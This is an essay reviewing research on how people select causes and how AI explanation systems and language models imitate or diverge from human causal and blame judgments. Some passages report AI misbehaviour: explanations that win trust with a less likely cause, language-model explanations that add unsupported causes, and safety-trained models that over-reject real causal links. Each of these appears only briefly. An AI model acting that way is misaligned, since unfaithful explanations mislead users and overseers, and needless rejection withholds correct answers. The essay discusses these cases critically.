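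Some invented figures show how large the difference can be. Suppose that 3 in 10 people in a district are malnourished and ten infections are circulating. Everyone has a 5% chance of catching each infection, and any of them will kill a malnourished person but nobody else. After one such death, the necessity and sufficiency formula gives 0.965 to the infection and 0.715 to the malnutrition, so it selects the infection. Yet eliminating that infection would lower a malnourished person's risk of dying only from 40% to 37%, whereas enough food would remove the risk. Woodward knows of no experiment on which cause people would choose here. If they chose the infection, he would want them to change the habit, and the intervention rationale supports that view.

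### Whose judgments would be the standard?

Young children do not select causes as adults do. In *Does normality influence children's causal selections?*, Ozdemir and Walker tested 96 children aged 5 to 7 and 179 adults. Their first experiment used music boxes that played when stars on top spun. One box needed two spinning stars (conjunctive) and another needed only one (disjunctive). Some stars spun reliably (normal) and others less so (abnormal). Adults picked the abnormal star 78% of the time in the conjunctive case and the normal star 79% of the time in the disjunctive case. Of the 32 children, 31 picked the normal star whether the box needed one star or two. A second experiment with different stars gave nearly the same result, 30 out of 32.

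In a third experiment, fans pushed balls across a miniature football pitch, so the children could see how each cause worked. They now chose the abnormal cause 43% of the time when both causes were needed, but only 6% of the time when either was enough. These percentages are rough because the experiment had only 32 children, but the difference between the two conditions was reliable. Ozdemir and Walker suggest that seeing the mechanism helped the children imagine what else could have happened. Across the three experiments, more than half of the children first answered "both", which Mill would have accepted, and the experimenters then pressed them to choose one.

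Children do pick out rule-breakers as causes, though less discerningly than adults. Ozdemir and Walker describe an earlier study in which bears were allowed to take pens but hedgehogs were not. Five-year-olds named the hedgehog as the cause of the pen shortage even when it did not know the rule, whereas adults took its ignorance into account.

Adults also differ among themselves. People who disagreed about abortion differed in their causal judgments about it, and coroners may differ from public health researchers. Local customs matter too. *Absence and Abnormality* notes that a man's bare head can cause shock in a synagogue. Even if people everywhere selected causes by the same process, they would name different causes wherever their rules differed. Neither of these recent sets of experiments can show whether the process is the same everywhere, because Güver and Kneer recruited native English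 speakers in the United States, and Ozdemir and Walker's participants were all English speakers based there.

### Predicting a judgment and justifying it

If a developer settled on one population and built a model that predicted its causal judgments perfectly, the model would show what those people think, but not whether they are right. Including the green cap would make a model of the festival ratings more accurate, but nobody should conclude from this that a bare head helps to set powder alight. A model that left out the cap could just as accurately predict the ratings of people who compared two versions. Accuracy cannot decide between these models because each predicts a different set of judgments.

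To decide whether the pull of norms is an error or a sensible habit, we need a standard other than agreement with people, such as whether changing the named factor would prevent the harm. In a malnourished district, for example, a model could agree with every coroner by naming infection as the cause of each death, yet a health service that acted on its explanations would still save very few of the people at risk.

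## How have AI systems been built to select causes as people do?

Much of this work began with the survey in which Miller urged AI researchers to study how people explain things to one another. He thought too many of them relied on their own idea of a good explanation, and that the experts who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what lay users need. Explanation tools at the time mostly ranked a model's inputs by how much they affected its output. Miller knew of no tool that used human biases to choose among causes, and he suggested several ways to build that in.

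He thought that a system could give better explanations if it could recognise the abnormal events in a causal chain. He expected this to be easy for models that already calculate probabilities and for systems with explicit rules of behaviour, but hard for others. Abnormality could also help when a question states no foil, the alternative outcome to compare against. For example, a program that diagnoses a patient with glaucoma could explain the diagnosis by comparing the patient with typical undiagnosed people, whose symptoms are closer to those of the general population.

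For responsibility, he recommended Chockler and Halpern's measure, because AI researchers could readily adopt its mathematics and it had outperformed other models in the triangle game. He reasoned that people are likely to find an event a better explanation if they consider it more responsible for the outcome. But the measure leaves out criticality, so it captures only part of how people attribute responsibility.

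People also prefer to cite deliberate actions. In one experiment that Miller describes, an accident happened on an icy road. People thought the water on the road was a better explanation if someone had sprayed it there on purpose than if someone had spilt it or a storm had left it. A developer could therefore mark which of a model's inputs record deliberate actions and have the system mention those first.

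His riskiest suggestion is that, if the aim is for people to trust a system, the simplicity, generality and fit with existing beliefs of an explanation should count at least as much as its likelihood. In another experiment from his survey, people explaining a patient's symptoms tended to choose one disease over several, even when the statistics they were given made the combination more likely. A system that copied this preference would sometimes win trust by giving the less likely explanation.

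The survey also describes a study that shows the danger of leaving too much out of an explanation. Researchers gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in accuracy and completeness, then asked them why the system had recommended those songs. People understood the system best when the explanations were both accurate and complete. They liked accurate but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification of them. A selected explanation is incomplete by design, so a developer who follows Miller risks leaving out something the user needs.

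### Replaying a lane change

CEMA (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems) explains what a self-driving car does in traffic. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) based its method of choosing causes on the counterfactual effect size model, which one of them, Christopher Lucas, had helped devise. CEMA needs a program that can simulate how a scene might continue, rather than a structural causal model of the traffic, which would have needed too many variables and constant revision. In the tests, this program was the car's own planning software, which predicts where other vehicles are heading and tries out possible manoeuvres.

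Suppose a self-driving car is going straight on towards a junction. Another car cuts in front of it and begins to slow down, and the self-driving car changes lanes. When a passenger asks why, CEMA goes through five steps:

1. It rolls the scene back a few seconds, to a point before the lane change.
2. It simulates 100 ways in which the scene could have continued. The self-driving car changes lanes in some of them and not in others.
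3. It describes each simulation by yes-or-no features, such as whether a vehicle slowed down, stopped or was slower than the self-driving car.
4. It measures how strongly each feature goes together with the lane change and ranks the features accordingly.
5. It turns the top-ranked causes into a sentence, using a program with fixed grammatical rules. The researchers avoided a language model for this step partly because it might have made things up.

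Some invented figures show how the ranking works. Suppose the 100 simulations came out like this:

| What another vehicle did | Simulations | Simulations with a lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead slowed down | 50 | 45 |
| Car ahead kept its speed | 50 | 10 |
| Lorry on a side road stopped | 50 | 28 |
| Lorry on a side road kept moving | 50 | 27 |

The self-driving car changed lanes in 90% of the simulations in which the car ahead slowed down and in 20% of those when it didn't. The lorry made almost no difference, so CEMA would cite the car ahead as the cause.

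CEMA can also give the purpose of an action. The planning software scores each simulated journey on its duration, its comfort and whether it ends in a collision. For each of these, CEMA calculates

average score with the lane change − average score without it,

and cites whichever has the largest difference. In the researchers' demonstration, the passenger first learns that changing lanes will save time. In reply to further questions, CEMA adds that the other car will be slower, and then that it will be slower because it is going to brake and turn right. The passenger can also ask what would have happened if the other car had not cut in. The answer is that the self-driving car would have gone straight on.

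CEMA splits each simulation into the time before the lane change and the time from then on. It scores the features separately in each part because a vehicle can matter in different ways at different times. Here the other car was going faster when it cut in and slower afterwards, so the effects could cancel out if CEMA averaged the two periods.

### How closely does CEMA follow the psychology?

Quillien and Lucas's effect size model scores a cause by its correlation with the outcome, whereas CEMA uses the weights from a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from several features at once. In the table, the correlation between the car ahead slowing down and the lane change is 0.70. An ordinary logistic regression on that feature alone would give it a weight of about 3.6.

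Now suppose traffic is so heavy that the car ahead slows down in 95% of simulations, while the chances of a lane change stay at 90% if it slows and 20% if it doesn't. The correlation falls to 0.45 because slowing down is now normal, but the regression weight is still about 3.6. CEMA could therefore keep citing the slowdown as a cause, even though it is now close to a standing condition and scores lower under the effect size model.

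The demonstration also leaves out prescriptive norms, since no feature records whether a driver broke a traffic rule. That may be an advantage, because such a system will not name a driver as the cause of a crash for breaking an irrelevant rule, as people did with Mark and the green cap. But its explanations to a passenger also cannot mention that the car ahead stopped where stopping was forbidden, which many people would consider the main point.

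Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four simulated scenes: the lane change, a junction, a roundabout and a merge into a queue. In each one, it chose causes that agreed with expert explanations from the researchers who had designed the planning software. Two of those researchers, Stefano Albrecht and Balint Gyevnar, also worked on CEMA. The test is therefore good evidence that CEMA can identify what the designers thought the car was responding to, but not that ordinary people would choose the same causes.

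CEMA still ranked the same main causes highest when the lane-change scene had 20 vehicles and 180 features, most of them irrelevant. The scores also changed little when the researchers ran fewer simulations, or when they made the software's predictions so uncertain that the other vehicles' possible actions were almost equally likely. This stability is useful when predictions are imperfect. But people in the urn games chose different causes when the probabilities changed, so a ranking that hardly responds to probabilities is probably missing part of how people select causes.

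### What passengers thought of the explanations

To test whether people liked CEMA's explanations, the researchers had 54 people watch short traffic animations and explain the car's behaviour in their own words. They chose 25 good explanations of each of the four scenes and mixed in five from CEMA. Another 200 people then rated ten explanations for each of two scenes on a five-point scale.

CEMA's explanations received an average rating of about 3.3, roughly 0.2 higher than the human ones. The difference was reliable when the CEMA explanations were unlabelled, but not when bold type marked them as the car's own. CEMA therefore did at least as well as carefully chosen explanations by people with no special expertise.

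The effect on trust was small. Half the participants answered nine questions about self-driving cars before reading any explanations, and the other half answered them afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group. They had all read human explanations as well as CEMA's, so CEMA's may not account for the whole difference. Both groups remained wary of self-driving cars, and several people said they would prefer more cautious driving to an efficient manoeuvre with a good explanation.

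Of the nine answers, agreement that self-driving cars make predictable decisions rose most, from 3.10 to 3.33. But the study did not measure whether participants could predict what the car would do next or spot a mistake.

CEMA could make some mistakes harder to spot. In the junction scene, the car pulls out without giving way, and the passenger asks whether this could have caused a collision. CEMA's answer is no, because the other vehicle was turning left and had stopped. This answer comes from the same software that made the car pull out. If that software is wrong about another driver, CEMA will probably repeat the error in an explanation that sounds sensible to the passenger.

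### Explaining a car by its purpose

CEMA began its answer to the passenger with a purpose, saving time, and some evidence suggests that people like such answers. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) analysed all the explanations by the 54 writers, which covered 14 traffic scenes. The writers had answered four questions about each scene they saw: what the car did, why it did that rather than something else to reach its goal, what influenced it, and what would have to change for it to act differently.

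A new group of 382 people rated the answers to the last three questions. They slightly preferred answers about reasons and influences to answers about what would have to change. The best predictor of a high rating was how much an explanation seemed to be about the car's goals, whichever question the writer had answered. Even when the question asked only for a description, 38% of the answers contained phrases expressing purpose, such as "in order to". Half the writers had read that the car was self-driving and half only that it was a car, but this made no detectable difference to the ratings or to how much purpose people saw in the explanations.

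In the drink-driving experiment by Warren and colleagues, by contrast, people were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones. One possible reason is that an alcohol limit is a simple rule, whereas people think of a car in traffic as having goals. The wording of the question may matter too. The writers were asked for counterfactuals like "If there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped", which gives no purpose for stopping, rather than ones like "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians", which does.

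Raters also preferred longer explanations and ones that mentioned more causes, and 73% of the explanations combined at least two of the approaches. These findings complicate the goal of building a system that names a single cause. People may select one or two causes out of dozens and still be disappointed by an explanation that gives only one.

Gyevnar and colleagues advise developers to decide what kind of explanation users need before choosing an algorithm, because popular tools that score a model's inputs cannot easily give the purpose of a decision. A customer refused a loan, for example, might reasonably expect to hear what the bank was trying to achieve, as well as which figures lowered the score. They also see a danger in talking about a machine's intentions. After a self-driving car crashes, a company could describe the car's actions as if a person had chosen them, and so draw attention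 away from the people who designed it.

The researchers' evidence consists of raters' opinions about whether an explanation was satisfying and whether it let them tell when to trust the car. The researchers did not check whether raters could actually tell when to trust it. It is also unknown whether explanations by purpose help people predict what a car will do.

### Giving a language model a theory to follow

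A developer without a simulator can describe a theory of explanation to a language model and ask it to follow the theory. *iLLuMinaTE* (Swamy, Romano and colleagues, 2024) does this to give feedback to students on online courses. The system first predicts whether a student will pass, using 45 measures of the student's activity in the first five weeks, such as how regularly they study. A standard explanation tool then estimates which measures mattered most to the prediction. One such tool, LIME, fits a simple model that behaves like the predictive model for cases close to the student's.

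A language model then selects from the tool's results, following one of eight sets of instructions. Seven come from theories of explanation, and the eighth just asks for step-by-step reasoning. The instructions based on abnormality tell the model to prefer causes that are abnormal, recent and within the student's control, and to select one explanation that meets all three criteria. A second prompt turns the selection into short, practical advice.

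These instructions include no formula for abnormality, so the language model has to determine what is unusual for a student. Unlike the effect size model, they also require that the student can control the cause. They would exclude a highly abnormal cause outside the student's control, however much it contributed to the prediction. That makes sense for advice, but it could mislead a teacher who wanted to know why the system predicted that the student would fail.

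The researchers generated 21,915 explanations with three language models and checked them against lists of yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o, which had also written some of the explanations, did most of the checking, and in a sample it agreed with human experts on about 95% of answers. The explanations based on abnormality also passed about 95% of the checks. But with the simpler of two prompts for contrastive explanation, between 35% and 55% of the explanations, depending on the tool, failed the check that they rely solely on the tool's results. A language model that selects causes may therefore also add some. An explanation that passed every check could still be unfaithful to the model that made the prediction, because the researchers compared it with the tool's results, and LIME only approximates that model.

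In the user study, 114 students read explanations supposedly about their own courses. They repeatedly chose among four explanations, three from iLLuMinaTE and one from a standard tool, and picked one of iLLuMinaTE's 89.52% of the time. Random choice would have given 75%, so the preference is real but weaker than it looks. Students' ratings did not differ significantly between the theories, so the experiment gives no evidence that they cared about abnormal causes in particular. They may simply have liked clear writing with practical advice.

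The students also chose what to do next, most often to study more regularly or attempt more problems. Swamy and colleagues then raised the corresponding measures for simulated students and had a prediction model estimate the results. Average predicted performance rose by 13.5% to 20.7%, depending on the explanation tool. However, no real student changed anything. The model had also learned only which habits went together with passing, and a habit can predict success without producing it, like the safety deposit box in Beckers's bank example.

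### Learning from people what to show

Another approach is to ask people which reasons they would want to see and have a system learn from their answers. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with an AI that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. For each review, the system highlighted the ten words that LIME identified as having most influenced the AI's judgment. The researchers had people mark the words they considered relevant in ten sample reviews. A small model learned from these answers to predict which words people would find relevant in new reviews, and the system greyed out the other highlighted words.

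Lai and colleagues took the idea of selection from Miller's survey. They describe three possible aims: to show what is relevant to the task, what would surprise the recipient, or what the recipient could change. They tested only relevance, so their results do not show whether selecting abnormal causes helps. But unlike the tests of CEMA and iLLuMinaTE, their experiments measured whether people noticed when the AI was wrong.

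In the first experiment, 118 people judged 20 reviews with the AI's help. The researchers had chosen the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Some participants saw all the highlighted words, while others first marked the sample reviews and then saw explanations adapted to their answers. The adapted explanations made people feel that the AI was more useful and that they understood it better, but did not reliably make their judgments more accurate. Marking the samples also made the task more demanding. The result was hard to interpret because everyone saw the same 20 reviews, and two of them accounted for a large share of the mistakes.

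The second experiment had 161 participants and used the majority opinion of people from the first, so its participants did not have to mark any words. Among those who saw a random selection of reviews, greying out words raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and reduced how often they followed the AI when it was wrong from 44.4% to 31.5%. It again made no reliable difference for those who saw the original 20 reviews. The benefit can therefore be large, but it depends on the reviews.

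It probably came from people's knowledge of film reviews. Words such as "this" and "to" don't indicate whether a reviewer liked a film, but the AI sometimes relied on them. For the randomly selected reviews that the AI got wrong, greying out such words raised the share of highlighted words that pointed to the right answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. People who know little about a task might grey out the wrong things, so Lai and colleagues suggest learning from experts instead.

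Greying out the word "this" leaves it visible, so a careful reader can still see that the AI relied on it. Deleting the word would make the explanation tidier, but it would also make the AI's reasoning look better than it was. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this conflict with faithfulness. For engineers looking for faults, they suggest keeping the whole explanation and highlighting whatever people would not expect the AI to use. In a film review, that means highlighting "this" and "to", which the system in their experiments greyed out.

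## Do language models pick causes and assign blame the way people do?

Swamy and colleagues let a language model decide which causes are abnormal, which works only if the model judges causes roughly as people do. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *MoCa*, using 144 short stories from 20 psychology papers on causal judgment. They had 25 people answer a yes-or-no question about each story. In one, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who is not allowed on, climbs up too, and the horse breaks. When asked whether Billy caused it to break, people tend to say yes.

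A clear majority said yes to 48 of the stories and no to 50. People were more evenly split on the other 46, so a model could match them there only by being undecided too. GPT-4 agreed with people on 43.1% of the stories, more than any other model in the study. Always answering no would have scored 34.7%. Models also had trouble with the stories that had clear answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was the best at telling a clear yes from a clear no, but given one story of each kind, it would rank them correctly only about two times in three.

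Two experts marked the features of each story, such as whether an event was abnormal and which kind of norm applied. Nie and colleagues then compared how often people and models answered yes with and without each feature. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to answer yes when the event was abnormal. This difference was larger in text-davinci-003 and absent in some smaller models. People, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1 also answered yes more often when the story involved a prescriptive norm rather than a statistical one. Text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT answered yes more often when the norm was statistical.

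Misreading the stories does not seem to explain the differences. When GPT-4 explained ten of its causal answers that had differed from people's, it got the facts right in all ten, so it apparently weighed them differently than people did.

The comparison averages over each feature separately, so it cannot show whether models, like people, reverse their preference when either cause is enough on its own. The stories also came from many experiments, and the abnormal ones may have differed from the rest in other ways. The newest models in the study date from early 2023, more than three and a half years before late 2026.

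### Giving the model a theory

Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, tried to close the gap by supplying the theory. Their program, HCR-Reasoner, answers questions of the form "Did X cause Y?" in three stages:

1. A language model lists the events in the story, their order and which one the question is about.
2. The model decides whether each event was necessary, whether it was sufficient, and whether it was a cause under Halpern's definition, which holds actual facts fixed. It also decides whether the event broke a norm and whether someone did it knowingly.
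3. Fixed rules turn these decisions into a yes or a no.

Under the rules, an event that was both necessary and sufficient is a cause. If the outcome needed several events together, an event counts as a cause if it broke a norm or was intentional. Otherwise, it counts only if its place in the order makes it more responsible than the others. If several events were each sufficient on their own, the earliest one counts. If those events happened at the same time, the language model compares how responsible each was, based on norms and intentions, and the most responsible one counts.

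In one story, Janet forgets to oil a factory machine, which is her job. Kate works in another department but knows how to oil it. She notices that Janet hasn't oiled it but does nothing, and the machine breaks down. The recorded human answer is that Kate's inaction caused the breakdown. HCR-Reasoner gives the same answer because her inaction was intentional, although she broke no rule. But in a similar experiment that Hitchcock and Knobe cite, people hardly considered Jane a cause when she failed to oil a machine that wasn't her job to oil.

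When two events happen at the same time and either is enough to cause the outcome, people see the one that follows a rule as more responsible than the one that breaks it. A language model asked the same question will probably choose the rule-breaker.

To test the program, the researchers built HCR-Bench, a set of 1,093 cases. They prepared 163 by hand from the causal judgment questions in BIG-Bench Hard, a widely used collection of difficult tests for language models. GPT-4o then wrote six new versions of 155 of these cases, with different characters and settings, which produced the other 930. The new versions kept the original answers, on the assumption that people would judge them the same way.

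| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with HCR-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8% | 71.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 68.1% |

Always answering yes would have scored 53.8%. GPT-4 reached only 64.3% when it completed the first two stages and then produced the final answer itself, so most of the improvement came from the fixed rules.

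Part of the improvement comes from how the test was constructed. Zhang and colleagues checked the rewritten cases by running the same rules on their own annotations, and the rules gave the recorded answer every time, so none of those 930 cases can show people departing from the theory. The original BIG-Bench Hard questions are a fairer test, although the researchers had annotated most of those too. GPT-4's accuracy on the original causal questions rose from 62.5% to 74.6%.

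HCR-Reasoner can also reach the right answer for the wrong reasons. GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on its decisions about necessity, which the rules mainly use to sort cases, and little on whether it had correctly identified the actual causes. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model was using shortcuts. Because the program explains each answer by citing the rule it applied, a user could receive a clear derivation based on a misreading of the story. The models in this study date from 2023 to early 2025.

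### What does it mean to match people?

On the original BIG-Bench Hard questions, the average person scores 69.6%, and all six models that Zhang and colleagues tested there scored higher than that with HCR-Reasoner. People can score lower than a model at giving human answers because the test turned divided opinion into a single right answer. If 51% of people said yes to a story, the test counts yes as correct, just as it would if everyone had said yes, and counts the other 49% as wrong.

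If 90% of people say yes to one story, 65% to a second and 51% to a third, and the majority answer counts as correct, a person picked at random would score 69% on average, while a program that always said yes would score 100%. Beating the average person on such a test therefore means that a program is better at predicting the majority, not that it is more like a person. The best human participant got every answer right, so the average is not the upper limit of human performance either.

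A model could instead reproduce how people's answers divide. If people split 51 to 49 over the cause in a story, a system that names the majority's choice will seem wrong to almost half its users. It might do better to present both causes. Nie and colleagues' scoring gives some credit for reflecting such splits because it has a category for ambiguous stories. They also tried to imitate a varied crowd by having text-davinci-003 answer as 25 different characters. Averaging the answers gave 39.7% agreement with people on the causal stories, compared with 41.3% without the characters.

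How a test defines a match matters because developers use the scores to guide their work. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor from Google, replaced the old causal judgment questions with a set that includes some of the *MoCa* stories. Accuracy on this set counts towards a model's general reasoning score, alongside arithmetic and logic. A developer who trains a model to raise that score has made human causal selection a design target, perhaps unintentionally.

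### Force, effort and blame

People can be responsible to different degrees. In the study mentioned earlier, Xiang and colleagues asked ten language models to rate, from 0 to 10, how much credit or blame each of two people deserved after trying to lift a box together. The prompt gave each person's strength, effort and force (strength multiplied by effort), as well as the weight of the box and the result.

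Suppose that a box takes 8 units of force to lift, and Ann and Bea fail to lift it:

| | Ann | Bea |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | 10 | 3 |
| Effort | 40% | 100% |
| Force | 4 | 3 |
| Blame based on force | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Blame based on actual and possible effort | 0.76 | 0.04 |

The first blame score is the fraction by which each person's force fell short of the maximum of 10. Bea's score is slightly higher, although she could not have tried any harder.

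The second is the average of two parts. One is how far the person's effort fell short of 100%, which is 0.6 for Ann and 0 for Bea. The other is the average of the chance that the person could have changed the result and the chance that their partner could not. Ann would have succeeded with an effort of 50% or more, which is 85% of the levels above her own, while Bea had no higher level. This part is therefore (0.85 + 1)/2, or about 0.93, for Ann and (0 + 0.15)/2, or about 0.08, for Bea.

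Human judgments follow the effort score, but the judgments of most models followed the force score. For failures, GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.71 with the force score and 0.34 with the effort score. GPT-4o's correlations were 0.70 and 0.21. Two of the weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B, tended to assign more blame to people who had exerted more force.

For successes, the evidence that models rely on force is weak. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the two scores at 0.82 and 0.79, and the largest Llama model's at 0.79 and 0.82. The two scores assign credit for successes in mostly the same way, so these cases reveal little about which one a model follows. Xiang and colleagues suggest that models may be worse at working out whether more effort would have turned a failure into a success. Larger models generally came closer to human judgments of failure, though force usually remained the better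 predictor of their ratings. The models had to answer immediately with a number, and the newest were about two years old by late 2026. Newer models that reason before answering may well do better.

### Blame in social situations

A more recent test covers intentions, orders and duties as well. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 7,639 questions in English and Chinese. In one case, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings and lets a platoon leader choose. The platoon leader knows workers are cleaning one of them but picks that one anyway. The soldier who carries out the order also knows, and the strike injures the workers. Models had to rate each person's responsibility, or blame, as high, medium, low or none. Other cases came from disputes people had posted on Reddit.

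The best model, Grok-4.3, gave the human answer 58.0% of the time. The average across all 32 models was 43.1% for responsibility and 39.8% for blame. Always answering "high" would have scored 42.7% and 31.5%, so the average model did barely better than that on responsibility.

The human answers came from only two experts in social psychology, who agreed on 86.8% of the original 8,800 questions. Yu and colleagues removed the 1,161 questions on which the experts disagreed, whereas BIG-Bench Hard hides disagreement by counting only the majority answer. The 58% figure therefore measures agreement with two specialists on cases they found clear enough to agree about.

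Removing the disputed cases should have made the test easier, but the models' prompts left out the written definitions of "high", "medium" and "low" that the experts used. Some of the models' mistakes may therefore come from drawing the lines between these levels differently. Yu and colleagues also checked whether models ranked the people in a case in the same order as the experts did, which depends less on the definitions. Grok-4.3 again did best, but its average correlation with the experts was 0.63, so the missing definitions don't fully explain the gap between models and experts.

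The researchers then looked inside five small models for signs of five factors that affect human blame: intention, free choice, foreknowledge, control over the outcome and a duty to prevent it. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect each factor from the model's internal activity just before it answered. In the three largest models, probes detected intention and duty with close to 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

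A probe can detect information that a model never uses, so Yu and colleagues also altered the models' internal activity. In all five models, strengthening the signal for intention or duty tended to raise the responsibility and blame the model assigned, and weakening it tended to lower them. Random changes of the same size did not have the same effect. The evidence was less consistent for free choice and foreknowledge, and weakest for control.

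This is good evidence that the models' judgments depend on some of the same factors as people's. But one of the five models, Llama-3.2-1B, matched the experts on only about 14% of the responsibility questions. A model can respond to intention and duty in the right direction and still assign the wrong amount of blame. Naming the five factors in the prompt did not reliably help. Compared with asking directly, it raised Kimi K2.5's accuracy on both kinds of question and lowered Grok-4.3's.

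Some of the commercial models were recent, but several were smaller, cheaper versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini. The larger open models agreed with the experts more than the smaller ones did, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

### Do models inherit human errors?

Most of the language models tested in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) did not share human biases about causes, even though language models learn from human writing. The study compared more than 20 models with 48 students on problems where either of two independent causes could produce an effect.

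Suppose lightning and a dropped match occur independently, each with a 50% chance. Either one always starts a fire, and nothing else does. If there is a fire but no match, there must have been lightning. If there is a fire and a match, the chance of lightning is 50%. The estimate for lightning should therefore be 50 percentage points lower with a match than without one, an effect called explaining away. In similar problems, the students' estimates were only about 10 points lower, while the difference was much larger for most models. Unlike most models, the students also treated one cause as evidence for the other before they knew whether the effect had occurred.

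Some of what looks like human error may be caution. The problems gave no probabilities, and the students' answers suggest they allowed for causes nobody had mentioned. If something else started a fire half the time, the correct drop in the example would be only 17 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) treated the stated causes as almost the only ones. That suits a textbook problem, but Dettki and colleagues warn that it could fail where uncertainty is unavoidable. An engineer investigating a crash, for instance, can rarely be sure the list of possible causes is complete.

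Models share at least one human weakness. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), adults and models ran their own tests to find out which objects set off a detector. Both had more trouble when only several objects together would set it off than when any one was enough. Some of the latest models came close to human accuracy but often chose less informative tests.

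Models can also infer causes where there are none. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, wrote 1,000 medical scenarios, each listing 20 to 100 patients. In every scenario, treated and untreated patients recovered at the same rate. On a scale where 0 meant that the treatment did not work, GPT-4o mini's median rating was about 76, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 50 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's was 45.

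People make this mistake too, but Carro and colleagues had no human group, so the ratings cannot show whether the models were more or less biased than people. The models, all from 2024, may also have avoided the ends of the scale. The researchers did not ask them to reason step by step, which would have helped them compare two recovery rates across a long list.

A newer study, *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026), tested 100 people on each task, along with nine models up to GPT-5.2. It described 26 actions by members of one community and 13 by members of another. The share of good actions was the same in both, 18 of 26 and 9 of 13. When asked to choose a teammate from either community, people chose the community with 13 actions more than 40% of the time, and most models chose it less often than people did.

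Preferring the larger community can be rational, although Mai and colleagues count it as a false pattern. Someone who began with no idea how either community behaves and updated by Bayes' rule would expect 67.9% good behaviour from the larger one and 66.7% from the smaller. The difference is tiny, but anyone forced to choose should pick the larger community every time. Another of their tasks gives better evidence of bias. When people and models rated how likely it was that ambiguous events were connected, the models tended to infer stronger causal links than people did.

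*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports the opposite error in models trained to be safe, which often reject causal links that are real. On ambiguous counterfactuals, larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones because they did not commit to an answer. The study attributes much of this to how the models tend to answer rather than to a lack of causal knowledge.

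People tend to judge a harmful action as worse than an equally harmful failure to act. *OMIT the Action* (2026) describes work from 2025 in which language models showed this bias more strongly than people did, but criticises that work for using only 13 pairs of stories. If the same is true of causal judgments, a model explaining a breakdown would be less likely than a person to name a missed inspection as a cause.

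## Do people learn more or act better when given human-style causes?

A language model trained to pick the same causes as people do might still give explanations that help no one. Tests of agreement don't measure whether an explanation helps the person who receives it learn how something works or decide what to do next. Psychologists have studied both uses with simple games. Their results give human-style selection some support, partly because listeners expect explanations to select causes this way, whether or not human causal judgments are any good.

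### What listeners read into a named cause

People who hear "E because C" learn more than that C happened and contributed to E. Kirfel and colleagues measured how much more by showing animated clips to 154 people. In some clips, two billiard balls each had to get past a barrier to hit a third ball and send it through a gate. One barrier let a ball through 80% of the time, the other 20%. Depending on the version, the third ball needed both hits or one. Other participants saw the motion-detector story, in which a boss had told one of two employees to stay away that morning.

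In the final task, participants knew whether the outcome needed both events (the conjunctive version) or just one (the disjunctive version), but not which event was abnormal, meaning unlikely or forbidden. They read that Ben, a fictional participant who had seen everything, had named a particular ball or employee as the cause. They then rated whether that cause was normal or abnormal, from 0 (definitely normal) to 100 (definitely abnormal). The mean rating was 85 in the conjunctive version and 41 in the disjunctive version. A rating of 41 is not far from "unsure", and about four in ten people in the disjunctive version leaned towards abnormal. People can therefore infer a lot about normality from a named cause in conjunctive cases, but rather little in disjunctive ones.

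Another 143 people knew which event was abnormal but not whether the outcome needed both events. On a scale from 0 (either was enough) to 100 (it needed both), they answered 74 on average when Ben named the abnormal cause and 27 when he named the normal one.

These answers are close to what Bayes' rule predicts. When participants chose explanations themselves, 87% named the abnormal cause if the outcome needed both events, and 33% did so if either was enough. If a listener starts out thinking the two structures are equally likely, hearing the abnormal cause should raise the probability that the outcome needed both to 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33), or about 0.73. Hearing the normal cause should lower it to 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67), or about 0.16. (Kirfel and colleagues give 0.275 for the normal cause, but that is the probability that either event was enough after hearing the abnormal cause.) So people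 infer about as much as they should from an abnormal cause, but somewhat less than they could from a normal one.

Listeners seem to do this by asking what they would have said themselves. In the second experiment, 80 people named the abnormal cause in the conjunctive case and the normal one in the disjunctive case, and they drew the strongest conclusions from Ben's choice. Another 44 always named the abnormal cause and 16 always named the normal one. These 60 drew conclusions in the same direction, but about half as strong. No single rule for choosing causes would match what all these listeners expect.

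A system that selects causes by a different rule than people use can mislead them with true statements. Suppose two pumps fail and a plant floods, although either failure alone would have caused the flood. The monitoring system always names the rarest event, so it names the failure of the more reliable pump. An engineer who interprets this as if a person had said it will think the flood probably needed both failures, repair the named pump, and consider the plant safe. But the other pump, which fails more often, can still flood the plant by itself.

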